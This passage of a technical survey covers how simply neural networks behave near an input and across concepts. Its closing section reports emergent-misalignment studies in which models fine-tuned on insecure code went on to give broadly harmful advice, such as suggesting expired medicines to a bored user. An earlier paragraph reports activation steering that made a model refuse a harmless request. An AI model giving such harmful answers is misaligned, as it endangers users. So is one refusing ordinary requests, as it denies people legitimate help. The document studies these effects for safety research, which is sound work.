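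A function can be simple by one of the three measures and complex by another. Bengio and colleagues point out that parity can be extended to a smooth function that depends only on the sum of the digits. This function varies along only one direction, but it flips d times along it, and a Gaussian kernel machine may still need a huge number of examples to learn it. Conversely, a network can have hundreds of linear regions with nearly the same slope. It is complex by the count of pieces, but a straight line would describe it well and a learner could copy it from a few examples.

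## Are neural networks simple close to a single input?

Researchers have studied local simplicity most closely in a small ball around a single input. Trained networks usually behave simply there if the ball is small enough. Some are exactly linear inside the ball, and many language models barely change their output. But the simple region can be tiny, its width depends on the direction, and a network can be simple inside it and still give a wrong answer.

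### Why a ReLU network is linear in pieces

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) adds up its inputs with some weights and a constant. It outputs the sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. Take a network with one input x, two of these units and one output y:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 1)

y = 2h₁ − 3h₂

A unit outputs zero if its sum is negative, and otherwise outputs the sum unchanged. So once we know which units are on, we can remove the "max" and simplify.

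| Input | Units that are on | Output |
|---|---|---|
| x below 0 | neither | 0 |
| x between 0 and 1 | the first | 2x |
| x above 1 | both | 2x − 3(x − 1) = 3 − x |

Each row is one linear region. ("Linear" here allows a constant term, like the 3 in the last row.)

Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020) explain in *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* that the same reasoning works for a network with many layers. For a given input, we set to zero all the weights leading into units that are off. The network is then a series of matrix multiplications, and multiplying the matrices together gives one matrix that maps the input to the output. This matrix is the same for every input that turns on the same units, so it changes only where some unit's sum crosses zero.

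A network with n units has at most 2ⁿ regions, because each unit is either on or off. Zhu and colleagues apply this to a ball around one input. If only C units can switch within the ball, it contains at most 2^C regions, and if none can, the network is exactly linear there. Almost every input has a ball around it in which no unit switches. As with Taylor's theorem, the argument doesn't give the ball's width, so one has to measure it.

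### How the regions change during training

Zhu and colleagues trained small networks to distinguish handwritten 0s from 4s in images of 6 × 6 pixels. Every two epochs (passes through the data), they computed an upper bound on the number of regions within a distance of 0.4 of each image. The boundaries between regions tended to move away from the training images during training, so the networks became simpler near the data. But the training images still had more regions around them than random images did.

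Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, followed larger networks for much longer. They measured local complexity, the number of units whose boundary cuts through a small neighbourhood of a point. To estimate it, they placed points a short distance from an input in several perpendicular directions, ran them through the network, and counted the units whose sums were positive for some points and negative for others.

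Local complexity around the data fell early in training, rose, and then fell again. In a network with four layers of 200 units, trained on 1,000 handwritten digits, the second fall began after about 10,000 of 100,000 steps. During this fall, the boundaries moved away from the data and gathered at the decision boundary, where the network's predicted label changes.

At about the same time, the networks became more robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to change the model's answer. The image classifier ResNet18 began to resist such attacks after about 10,000 steps, and by 200,000 steps it was almost as accurate on attacked images as on ordinary ones. Humayun and colleagues had removed batch normalisation, a common component of image classifiers, from this network. They found no such late improvement in networks that kept it, so many image classifiers may never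 go through this phase.

Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, give a theoretical reason for the link with robustness. They define local complexity as the average density of region boundaries around the data, after adding a little random noise to each unit's constant. A unit counts for more if its sum changes steeply with the input and is close to zero. They prove that this density limits the network's total variation, which measures how much the output changes, on average, as the input moves. But a limit on the average doesn't rule out a sharp change in some direction at one particular input, which is what an attacker looks for.

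The newest work identifies a possible mechanism. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, study activations, the numbers inside a network as it processes an input. In many networks, a few activations grow to be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The distance from a layer's activations h to the boundary of a unit with weights w and constant b is

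|w·h + b| / ‖w‖,

so one very large activation can push every boundary away. Suppose that w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = 0. With h = (1, −0.5), the distance is 0.2, and a small nudge can switch the unit. With h = (100, −0.5), it is 59.6. The proof assumes that one activation dominates the rest at every layer and that the weights don't cancel its effect.

To test this, Fahradyan and colleagues set the four or six largest activations to zero in trained networks. They then recounted the boundaries near the data and measured how many predictions stayed the same under attack.

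| Network | Boundaries near the data, before and after | Predictions unchanged by an attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny (images) | 47.6 and 62.0 | 39.8% and 21.9% |
| Small GPT (Shakespeare) | 11.7 and 43.1 | 59.4% and 2.0% |
| Pythia 160M (general text) | 2,483 and 3,256 | 6.6% and 1.0% |

Zeroing the same number of random activations changed very little, which is good evidence that the large ones matter. But zeroing the large activations also damaged the networks in other ways (Pythia's accuracy fell from 41% to 21%), and this damage may itself make a network easier to attack. Even with no activations zeroed, Pythia, the only network here trained on a broad range of text, kept just 6.6% of its predictions under attack. Its boundaries had moved away from the data during training, but not far enough to protect it from the attack.

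### Why counting regions isn't enough

Neighbouring regions can have almost the same slope. If we replace the 3 in the two-unit network with 0.01, the output becomes 2h₁ − 0.01h₂. This network still has three regions, but for x > 0 its graph is almost a straight line, with a slope of 2 up to x = 1 and 1.99 beyond that.

*Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders et al., 2022) proposes a measure that captures the difference. It is the area between the network's output along the path from one input to another and a straight line joining its outputs at those two inputs. From x = 0 to x = 2, the area is 1.5 for the original network and 0.005 for the altered one, although the path crosses two regions in both networks.

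They then trained ResNet18 networks of increasing width on small photographs, 20% of which had wrong labels. The number of regions grew steadily with width. The area rose and then fell, and it closely tracked the error on new images once the networks were large enough to fit all their training data. The widest networks therefore had the most regions but were closer to linear than some narrower ones, so ranking these networks by region count alone would put them in the wrong order.

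Another measure of simplicity is how far from an input the linear approximation stays accurate. *Neural Expansion* (2026) reports this distance for networks that classify handwritten digits, using 50 images. It counts the approximation as accurate while the predicted and real outputs point in nearly the same direction. Before training, the approximation held for a distance of only 0.2 to 0.4 in any direction from the image. After training, it held to about 0.4 in the directions that affect the output most and to about 1.2 in those that affect it least. Training therefore made these networks more linear around each image, but mainly in the directions that affect the output least.

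### Freezing a language model at one prompt

Language models aren't piecewise linear. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, nevertheless reproduces a model's output at a given prompt with a linear map. A language model first turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. Three kinds of operation in the later layers are non-linear:

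- **Attention** takes a weighted average of information from different tokens, and the weights depend on the prompt.
- **Normalisation** divides a list of numbers by a measure of its own spread.
- **Gating** multiplies a number by a factor that itself depends on the input.

Golden runs the model on a prompt and treats the attention weights, the divisors and the gating factors as constants, fixed at the values they took. The remaining operations only multiply by constants and add, and the models he uses have no constant terms in their layers. The output is therefore a sum of one matrix per token, each multiplied by that token's embedding. He obtains the matrices by having the software compute derivatives while it ignores any change in the frozen parts, and he calls the result the detached Jacobian. (A Jacobian is the matrix of a function's derivatives.)

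This map's output differs from the model's by about one part in a million with 32-bit arithmetic and about one part in a thousand with 16-bit arithmetic. Golden applied the method to several families of models. The largest model was a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters.

For example, the Swish function multiplies x by a gate, sigmoid(x), which lies between 0 and 1. At x = 2 the gate is 0.881, so freezing it there turns the function into the straight line 0.881x.

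| x | Swish | Frozen at x = 2 | Tangent at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 2.1 | 1.87 | 1.85 | 1.87 |
| 3 | 2.86 | 2.64 | 2.85 |
| −2 | −0.24 | −1.76 | −2.60 |

The frozen line equals the function at x = 2, but its slope is 0.88, while the function's slope there is 1.09, because the line leaves out the change in the gate. For small changes to the input, it is less accurate than the ordinary tangent.

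Golden says that the map holds only at the exact prompt for which he computed it, and that the matrices are extremely different a short distance away. He adds that this matters less for language models than for other networks, since real prompts use only a fixed set of embeddings. But to understand a whole concept, we need to look at other prompts, and each has its own map.

Any function has a linear map that reproduces its output at a single non-zero input. For a function f of one number, the map is multiplication by f(x)/x, where x is that input. An accurate match at one input is therefore no evidence that the network is simple over a region. Similarly, a constant classifier can perfectly fit a region that contains only one point.

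Golden's map is more informative than an arbitrary one because its matrices follow the model's own computation. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", a few directions account for most of each matrix's effect, and many of them correspond to words such as "bridge" and "highway". But in Llama 3.2 3B, each matrix has 3,072 rows and columns, or about 9.4 million entries. The model's behaviour at that prompt may be simpler than one would expect from the size of the matrices, but one can't tell from the map how the model behaves at another prompt.

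Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, come closer to testing a region because they compare ordinary derivatives at different prompts. For each layer of Gemma-2-2B, they computed the Jacobian at 50 prompts and measured how similar the directions with the largest effects were, on a scale from 0 to 1. The similarity reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers and was lower in the middle layers. For prompts about a single subject, such as clouds, it was about 0.5 in the middle layers and more consistent overall.

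Skifstad and colleagues used one fixed linear approximation per layer to steer the model away from toxic text, and the share of toxic outputs fell from 4.16% to 0.18%. However, their controller measures the model's activations at each layer and adjusts the steering, so it can work even when the approximation is fairly rough. Their evidence also concerns single layers, and small errors in each layer can add up over the whole model.

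### Plateaus with sharp edges

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) rotated activations from ordinary text in four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, keeping each activation's length fixed. They ran the rotated activations through further layers and measured how fast the result changed as the angle increased. It changed slowly near the original activation and fastest after a rotation of about 90 degrees.

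They also rotated from one real activation towards another. The result changed slowly near each end and quickly in between, as if a ridge separated two basins. There was no such ridge between synthetic activations with matching statistics, and the ridge's height alone distinguished real pairs from synthetic ones with an AUC of 0.938 to 0.996. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, refusals and compliant answers were in different basins, and pushing the activation for just one token into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless request.

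Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found similar plateaus by gradually changing the proportions in which they mixed the activations of two prompts. For "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" instead of "very", the output hardly changed at first, jumped about halfway, and then hardly changed again. When the prompts ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed steadily, which suggests that both prompts lie in one region. Untrained models had no plateaus, and the plateaus' edges became sharper with more training and in larger models.

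These plateaus are much larger than linear regions. On a path between two unrelated prompts in Qwen2-0.5B, the output jumped only once, while hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer switched sign. The model is very complex along this path if we count linear pieces, but its output is nearly constant on each side of the jump, so a linear approximation fits well up to the jump and fails beyond it.

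The width of a plateau also depends on the direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, pushed activations along directions that correspond to ideas such as wealth or gender, and along mixtures of two of them. If only the size of a push mattered, a mixture would break the plateau at the same distance as a single idea. In all six models they tested, the mixtures had to go further, though their fitted curve implies a difference of only about 5% for an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions. (Janiak and colleagues had found Gemma to be an exception to their results, but Gemma-2-9B was one of these six models and did have plateaus.)

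A likely cause is that later layers undo small disturbances. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), researchers added a vector to a language model's activations and tracked it through the later layers. The disturbance shrank exponentially, and the activations turned back towards their original direction.

At far smaller scales, networks again stop behaving simply because computers round numbers. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, changed the embeddings in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B by microscopic amounts. Most of these changes had no effect on the output, and a few made it jump suddenly. When the changes were large enough, their effect outweighed the rounding error and the models responded more as their derivatives predict. In practice, shrinking the ball therefore doesn't always improve a linear approximation.

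The jumps were tiny, so they matter mainly when the model is almost undecided. Islam and colleagues set up a near-tie between two possible next words and tested a fine grid of inputs around it that differed by at most a few hundred-millionths. Neighbouring inputs gave different answers about 16% of the time, and in one plane the answers formed 861 separate patches.

These experiments all change the numbers inside a model, not the words of a prompt, so they don't show how a model responds to a reworded sentence. A plateau also shows only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. For example, a model can give "I'm Muslim" the wrong label even when the sentence is in the middle of a wide plateau.

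### Adversarial examples and the dispute about linearity

Adversarial examples are the best-known evidence against simple behaviour near an input. Altering each pixel of a photograph by a few hundredths almost never changes the correct label, but it often changes the model's label. The model's behaviour near the photograph is then more complicated than the rule people want, which is constant there.

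Ian Goodfellow and colleagues argued in the mid-2010s that networks are vulnerable to small, deliberate changes in their inputs because they are too linear. Suppose a network computes a weighted sum of the 784 pixels in an image, and every weight is 0.1 or −0.1. If an attacker changes each pixel by 0.03, always in the direction that raises the output, the output rises by 784 × 0.1 × 0.03, or about 2.4. If the changes have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the typical effect is about 0.08. The attack can therefore have 28 times the typical effect of random noise of the same size, and this ratio grows with the square root of the number of pixels.

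Humayun and colleagues found the opposite association, with networks becoming more robust as they became more linear around their data. Both can be right, because a linear function may be steep or nearly flat. If it is steep, many small changes to the input add up to a large change in the output, as in the example. A network that is nearly flat around each image and changes at the decision boundary is hard to attack. Robustness therefore depends more on how steep the function is, and how far away the boundary is, than on whether the function is linear. However, most of the evidence for the late gain in robustness comes from fairly small networks, and Pythia's result suggests that the gain may not extend to language models.

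A network can also have adversarial examples inside a ball where it is exactly linear, because the decision boundary can run through the ball. For the purposes of repair, such a network is simple, even though it gives wrong answers in part of the ball.

### What attribution methods can't reveal

Even where behaviour near an input is simple, some popular explanations can't reveal it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a result about methods that, like SHAP, divide a prediction among an input's features and have two properties:

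- A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its average output on a set of baseline inputs.
- A method is linear if, when the model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's share depends only on its own function.

The two-unit network shows a problem with completeness. Its output is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, so with x = 0 as the baseline, completeness requires the only feature to get a share of 1 at x = 2. Another network, y = 0.5 · max(0, x), has the same outputs at both points and so gets the same share. But raising x from 2 to 2.1 lowers the first network's output to 0.9 and raises the second's to 1.05. We therefore can't tell from a positive share whether a small increase in x will raise or lower the output.

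Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this to a user who sees only the shares and has to decide between two hypotheses about a model near an input, such as whether raising a feature raises or lowers the output. In the worst case, the chance of correctly accepting the first hypothesis and the chance of correctly rejecting it add up to no more than 1, which is no better than a coin toss. The theorem applies when the baseline inputs lie outside the neighbourhood and the class of models is flexible enough to bend in between, as ReLU networks are.

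Bilodeau and colleagues found failures beyond the worst case, both on average over a family of simple polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. The theorem's proof assumes features that can take more than a few values, so it doesn't directly apply to explanations of text that treat each word as either present or missing. It also doesn't cover LIME, which belongs to a different group of methods.

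The solution is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model many times. For the two-unit network, testing x = 1.9 and x = 2.1 gives 1.1 and 0.9, which answers the question. The derivative at x = 2 would also answer it, but only for small changes. Repeated testing takes more work when there are many features or the neighbourhood is wide, and it covers only the kinds of change that someone thought to test. CoAlign already works this way, so the theorem does not count against it.

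## Is behaviour simple across a whole concept?

A plateau around one prompt is weak evidence about a whole concept, because the concept's members can be far apart. CoAlign needs one simple rule to cover all of them. Most of the evidence is about the answers trained models give rather than the answers people want.

### One linear map for a whole relation

The best evidence that models behave simply over a whole class of inputs concerns facts. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied 47 relations, such as which instrument a musician plays. When a language model completes "Miles Davis plays the", its middle layers build an internal representation of Miles Davis, s. Its last layer produces another representation, o, which the model converts into the word "trumpet". Many non-linear steps lie between s and o. Hernandez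 and colleagues tried to replace them all with one linear map per relation:

o ≈ βWs + b

To find W, they computed the matrix of derivatives of o with respect to s for each of eight musicians and averaged the eight matrices. The constant b is the average, over the same musicians, of o minus the matrix times s. The factor β makes the map steeper, because W alone underestimates how much the output changes. They then applied the map to other musicians and counted how often its top word matched the model's.

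In GPT-J, a language model from 2021, the map matched the model's answer for over 60% of subjects in almost half of the relations. The model's behaviour can therefore be simple across a whole class, such as musicians, even when the names in it have nothing in common. This simplicity appears only after the early layers have processed the name, and the same method did far worse when applied to the name's initial embedding. Taylor's theorem doesn't explain the map's success, because the map is no longer a tangent when β is 2.25.

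No linear method matched GPT-J on more than 6% of company CEOs, although the model named 69 of them correctly. The linear methods failed most often on relations whose answers are names of people or companies.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found the same spread in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. The map matched the model for 87.5% of capital cities and 7.5% of people's fathers. (Both figures are probably a little high, because the settings were tuned on the subjects used for scoring.)

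Some of the successes are less impressive than they look. OLMo began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people when asked which university each had attended. The test compares only first words, so a map that always produced "University" would score 59%.

Whether a relation has a good linear map seems to depend heavily on how often its facts appear in the training data. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often the two halves of each fact, such as "France" and "Paris", occurred together. Relations reliably had a good linear map once their pairs had co-occurred about 1,000 times on average in the training data for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. Rohweder and colleagues could also predict which relations the map would work for from what the model associates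 with a subject when the prompt doesn't mention the relation. Their score, computed from the neutral prompt "X is known for", had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the map's success.

This is discouraging for some of the concepts CoAlign's users would bring. For example, a company's own rule about its products may hardly appear in the pretraining data, so the model may have no simple internal direction for it. This is a guess, because these studies cover facts, not labels.

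### Labels for whole sentences

Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, study something closer to classification. They asked two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, about the language, tense, truth or subjectivity of thousands of sentences. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier whose only input is the model's representation of the sentence, to predict the model's answer. They measured the match with F1, which is 1 for a perfect match.

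For tense and truth, the probes scored about 0.90 or higher on both models. For language, they scored 0.98 on Llama and 0.62 on Gemma. For subjectivity, the probe scored 0.88 on Llama, so Llama's behaviour on this question was fairly simple. However, Llama's answers scored only 0.63 against the correct labels, slightly below the 0.64 from always choosing the most common label.

The probes show that a few directions in the representation are enough, but each probe was trained on 6,500 to 8,000 sentences, and CoAlign has to work with a few labels. Hernandez and colleagues needed only eight examples, but they also had the model's derivatives, which a CoAlign user doesn't supply. When they fitted an ordinary linear regression to eight examples, it matched the model less often. Khani and Ribeiro illustrate learning from a handful of points with a two-dimensional drawing, but a text's representation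 has a thousand or more dimensions. A local model can learn from a few labels in that many dimensions only if pretraining has already made the relevant direction prominent.

### Similar sentences, different answers

The commercial sentiment model that treated "I really liked this place" and "I really like this place" differently made other mistakes of this kind. Ribeiro and Lundberg report a series of four sentences that one tester reached by following AdaTest's suggestions. All four are negative, and a person could state the rule in a few words. The model's confidence that the sentence was positive was 0 for "This is not good", 0.28 for a sentence that began "I didn't think" and complained about a pizza, 0.6 for a similar sentence about Thai escargot, and 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

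Because the tester was looking for failures, these examples can't show how common failures are. Contrast sets give a better idea. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts slightly edit items from ten existing test sets. The edits usually changed the correct answer, whereas adversarial changes leave it the same. In one film review, "fails miserably to create any meaningful connection" became "creates a deep connection", which changed the label from negative to positive. A model is consistent on a contrast set if it gets the original and every edited version right. For four of the datasets, the researchers also tested themselves, each answering only items that someone else had edited.

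| Dataset | Model, original | Model, edited | Model consistent | People, original | People, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Perspectrum (for or against a claim) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Quoref (who or what a passage refers to) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES (applying a passage to a new situation) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

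On the film reviews, the model was wrong on about 6% of originals and 16% of edited versions, and it got at least one version wrong in 22% of pairs. The first two figures add up to almost exactly the third, so the model must rarely have got both versions of a review wrong. We would expect this if it failed by giving both versions the same label.

A model can fail a contrast set without being patchy. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning "with" belongs to "talks", while in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". A grammar parser got every version right in only 17.3% of such sets. Gardner and colleagues conclude that it relied on the words "demanded talks with" and mostly ignored what came next. The parser's rule was simpler than the correct one, the reverse of the escargot case.

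### Do newer models still do this?

The models in the contrast-set study date from around 2019. More recent tests mostly reword an input without changing its meaning, so a model with one simple rule for the meaning should give the same answer to both versions.

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, rewrote a large multiple-choice exam and gave it to 23 models. Replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.72 points on average, and rearranging the sentences lowered it by 1.64. The first figure probably overstates the models' sensitivity to wording. One published example turns the psychologist Abraham Maslow's "hierarchy of needs" into a "ladder of necessities", which would confuse many students too. The second figure is a fairer estimate, although answers that changed in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

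*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests 46 models on 541 instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, and on nine variants of each. GPT-5, the best of the models, followed 95.9% of the original instructions, but it followed all ten versions of an instruction only 78.4% of the time. Some variants changed the task or added a requirement. Counting only the original and three pure rewordings, GPT-5 succeeded on all four versions 90.4% of the time. If each version had failed independently 4.1% of the time, that figure would have been about 85%, so GPT-5's failures were concentrated on particular instructions. Smaller models were much less consistent. Qwen3-8B could fail many tasks when a limit changed from "at most 600" words to "at most 610".

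Wording probably matters most where the right answer is unclear. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) reports a test of whether models can tell which requirements an automatic checker could verify. Rewording a requirement changed a model's judgement more often in borderline cases than in clear ones. CoAlign steers its users towards borderline cases, so some of the disagreements it finds may depend on the wording of one sentence.

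The latest evidence also shows models following rules that are too simple. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted every noun from inference problems, which makes many of them impossible for people to solve. Qwen3.8-27B still got about 68% of the MultiNLI problems right after a correction for its tendency to favour one answer, compared with 89% before the deletion and 33% by chance. On ANLI, a set of problems written to fool strong models, its accuracy fell from 75% to about 45%.

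One explanation is that the models had memorised MultiNLI. To test this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new problems from text written after 1 September 2026. Some imitated MultiNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known clues, such as negation in contradictions. With nouns deleted, all eight language models coped better on the imitations than on the other problems. With function words such as "not" deleted instead, the advantage reversed. The models were therefore relying partly on such words, even in problems they couldn't have seen.

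In the models these studies cover, behaviour across a kind of input is neither chaotic nor reliably simple. Most answers stay the same when the question is reworded, and the remaining errors come from a mixture of small patches and shortcuts. None of the studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better.

### Right answers that depend on the wrong part of the input

A model can also be right across most of a concept for a reason unrelated to that concept. Concept bottleneck models are image classifiers that first predict concepts, such as "red fruit", and then use those predictions to choose a label. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) tested whether each concept prediction depends only on the relevant part of the image.

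In photographs of birds, blacking out the body part that a concept describes changed the prediction by 0.113 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.107 for an unrelated part. For example, a model could still predict the colour of a tail it couldn't see, apparently from the head and body. This works when the colours appear in their usual combination but fails on a bird with an unusual tail.

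A network's prediction about one part of an input can depend on the other parts even when the data contains no correlations between them. Raman and colleagues made simple pictures in which each position held a square or a triangle, chosen independently of the others. Adversarial changes to the rest of the picture could still move the prediction for one shape by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers.

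Networks with fewer layers were less affected. Training on more varied combinations of concepts also helped with ordinary images, where the test swapped in another picture with the same concept value. Early stopping, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and adversarial training did not solve the problem without lowering accuracy. Two newer designs reduced the effect of adversarial changes from 1.0 to 0.72 and 0.64, but on the same pictures they were more sensitive to blacking out an irrelevant shape (0.36 and 0.33, up from 0.05).

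The finding about varied combinations agrees with Khani and Ribeiro's experiment on Amazon reviews, where GPT-3's more varied reviews seem to have removed the shortcut. A local model trained on a few similar seeds lacks varied examples, like a bird classifier that has never seen an odd tail.

### When is a local model most useful?

A local model is most useful when the user wants a simple rule and the global model's errors lie in small patches. A few labels can teach the local model the rule. The user is unlikely to guess where the global model's errors are, but the local model has learned only from the concept's examples, so it is unlikely to make mistakes in the same patches.

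Suppose there are two possible labels, the global model is wrong on 5% of a concept, and the local and global models' errors are independent. A user who labels random examples would then need 20 labels on average to find each global error. The next table gives the number if the user labels only examples where the two models disagree.

| Local model's error rate | Labels per global error found | Global errors that cause a disagreement |
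|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 | 99% |
| 5% | 2.0 | 95% |
| 20% | 5.8 | 80% |
| 50% | 20 | 50% |

A local model as accurate as the global one reduces the work tenfold, while one that guesses at random saves no work and leaves half of the errors undetected. The labels used to correct the local model also help improve it, but they are worth the effort only if it improves quickly.

Patchiness also matters. When a global model starts at 23.5%, as on downward monotonicity, its errors are easy to find without a local model. The escargot sentences are a much better case for a local model, because the rule is easy and nobody would have guessed which dish would cause a mistake.

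Exceptions remove this advantage because the local model has to learn each one. Suppose that a fifth of a concept consists of 40 equally common kinds of exception, and that the local model gets a kind right only after seeing an example. It would be wrong on about 16% of the concept after 50 random labels, and on about 7% after 200. Steering would speed this up, but most of the early disagreements would be the local model's mistakes. The global model, with far more training data, might already handle many of the exceptions correctly. A relation like "father of" is the extreme case, because every input has its own answer and there is no rule to learn.

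How many exceptions a concept has depends partly on where the user draws its boundary. If the religion concept contains only sentences that state somebody's religion, they are all neutral and the local model has almost nothing to learn. If it contains every sentence that mentions religion, it includes "I love Islam" and the complaint about the rude priest, and labelling those correctly requires most of a general sentiment model's abilities. The narrow concept is easy to teach but excludes "I love Islam", so the local model can't reliably detect when a shortcut causes that sentence to be mislabelled. The wide concept includes the sentence but needs many more labels.

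## Does a local lesson stay local?

A local model only has to be right inside its own concept. But the global model also has to learn the lesson, and all the concepts share its weights, so training on one example can change its answer to any input. A CoAlign user wants a large change inside the concept and almost none elsewhere.

### Local elasticity

He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, call a model locally elastic if training it on one input changes its predictions more for similar inputs than for dissimilar ones. To measure this, they take one training step on an input x and compare the change at another input x′ with the change at x itself:

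S(x, x′) = |change in the prediction at x′| / |change in the prediction at x|.

A value of 0 means that the step did not change x′, and a value of 1 means that it changed x′ as much as it changed x.

Linear models are not locally elastic. In a linear model with a constant term, a gradient step on x changes the prediction at x′ by |x·x′ + 1| / (‖x‖² + 1) times as much as the prediction at x. This ratio can be very large when x′ is far from x. With a single feature, a step on x = 1 changes the prediction at x′ = −10 by 4.5 times as much as the prediction at x.

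For a very wide network with one layer of ReLU units and random weights, He and Su show that one has to multiply this ratio by the share of units active at x that are also active at x′. In the example this share is about 28%, so the ratio falls to 1.3. Distant inputs tend to have fewer active units in common, so a step on one has less effect on the other. A ratio of 1.3 is still not local, but their experiments suggest that this reduction is stronger in trained networks than in random ones.

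They trained ReLU networks to separate two classes of points on curved or folded shapes in three dimensions. The correlation between the ratio and the distance along the shape was −0.97 on one pair of shapes and −0.92 on the other. In networks of the same size without the non-linear units, the correlations were −0.48 and −0.14.

The evidence from photographs is weaker. He and Su trained a large image classifier, ResNet-152, for one step on a picture of a tabby cat, and repeated this with 50 different pictures. In a rank test, predictions for tiger cats changed significantly more than predictions for warplanes (p = 0.0007). But the average ratio was 4.4 for tiger cats and 6.6 for warplanes, the reverse of the expected order. Perhaps a few steps had a very large effect on the warplanes, since extreme values affect an average much more than a ranking.

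*Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets* (Dan, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) tracked the effect through training. They changed He and Su's measure to compare the probabilities a classifier gives to all classes before and after a step, and averaged it over 20 images from each class. In image classifiers, the influence of a step on other images of the same class stayed fairly constant during training, while its influence on other classes fell. The original measure did not show this separation.

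The pattern was different in a network that Dan and colleagues trained to predict a number. The influence of one input on others was small at first, rose quickly while the error was falling, and then stayed high. This network became less local as it learned, so local elasticity isn't a fixed property of neural networks.

Even strong local elasticity would only partly help a CoAlign user, because a lesson can still spread to similar inputs that need a different answer, as AdaTest's first repair of the immigration errors did. If networks are locally elastic, most of the errors a lesson introduces should be close to the concept's boundary.

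### Emergent misalignment

Some lessons spread much further. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it suggested that a bored user look for expired medicines to take. It gave misaligned answers to a set of selected questions 20% of the time, compared with 0% before training. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

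Training on secure code did not have a similar effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suggested that the answers' apparent intent mattered more than their content.

Emergent misalignment weakens with distance from the training data, even though it looks like strong evidence against local elasticity. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how far each of 822 ordinary user prompts was from the average of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, another language model rated how harmful each answer was. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

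That correlation overstates how predictable individual prompts are, because Li and colleagues computed it on averages of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer. Distance also failed to predict the effect of adding a few random tokens to the end of a question. Depending on the model, the average rating for the same question then varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100. So a lesson generally spreads more to similar prompts, but its spread can depend heavily on small details of a prompt.

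Surface features of the training data matter too. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found another such feature, the length of the answers. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, and then on the risky advice again. The first round of risky advice made the model misaligned. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the second round did make the model misaligned again. The original misalignment was real, but the apparent immunity came largely from the difference in length.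 The sentences a generator writes for a concept may also share a length or style that the model learns as a cue.

#### Can better training avoid the spread?

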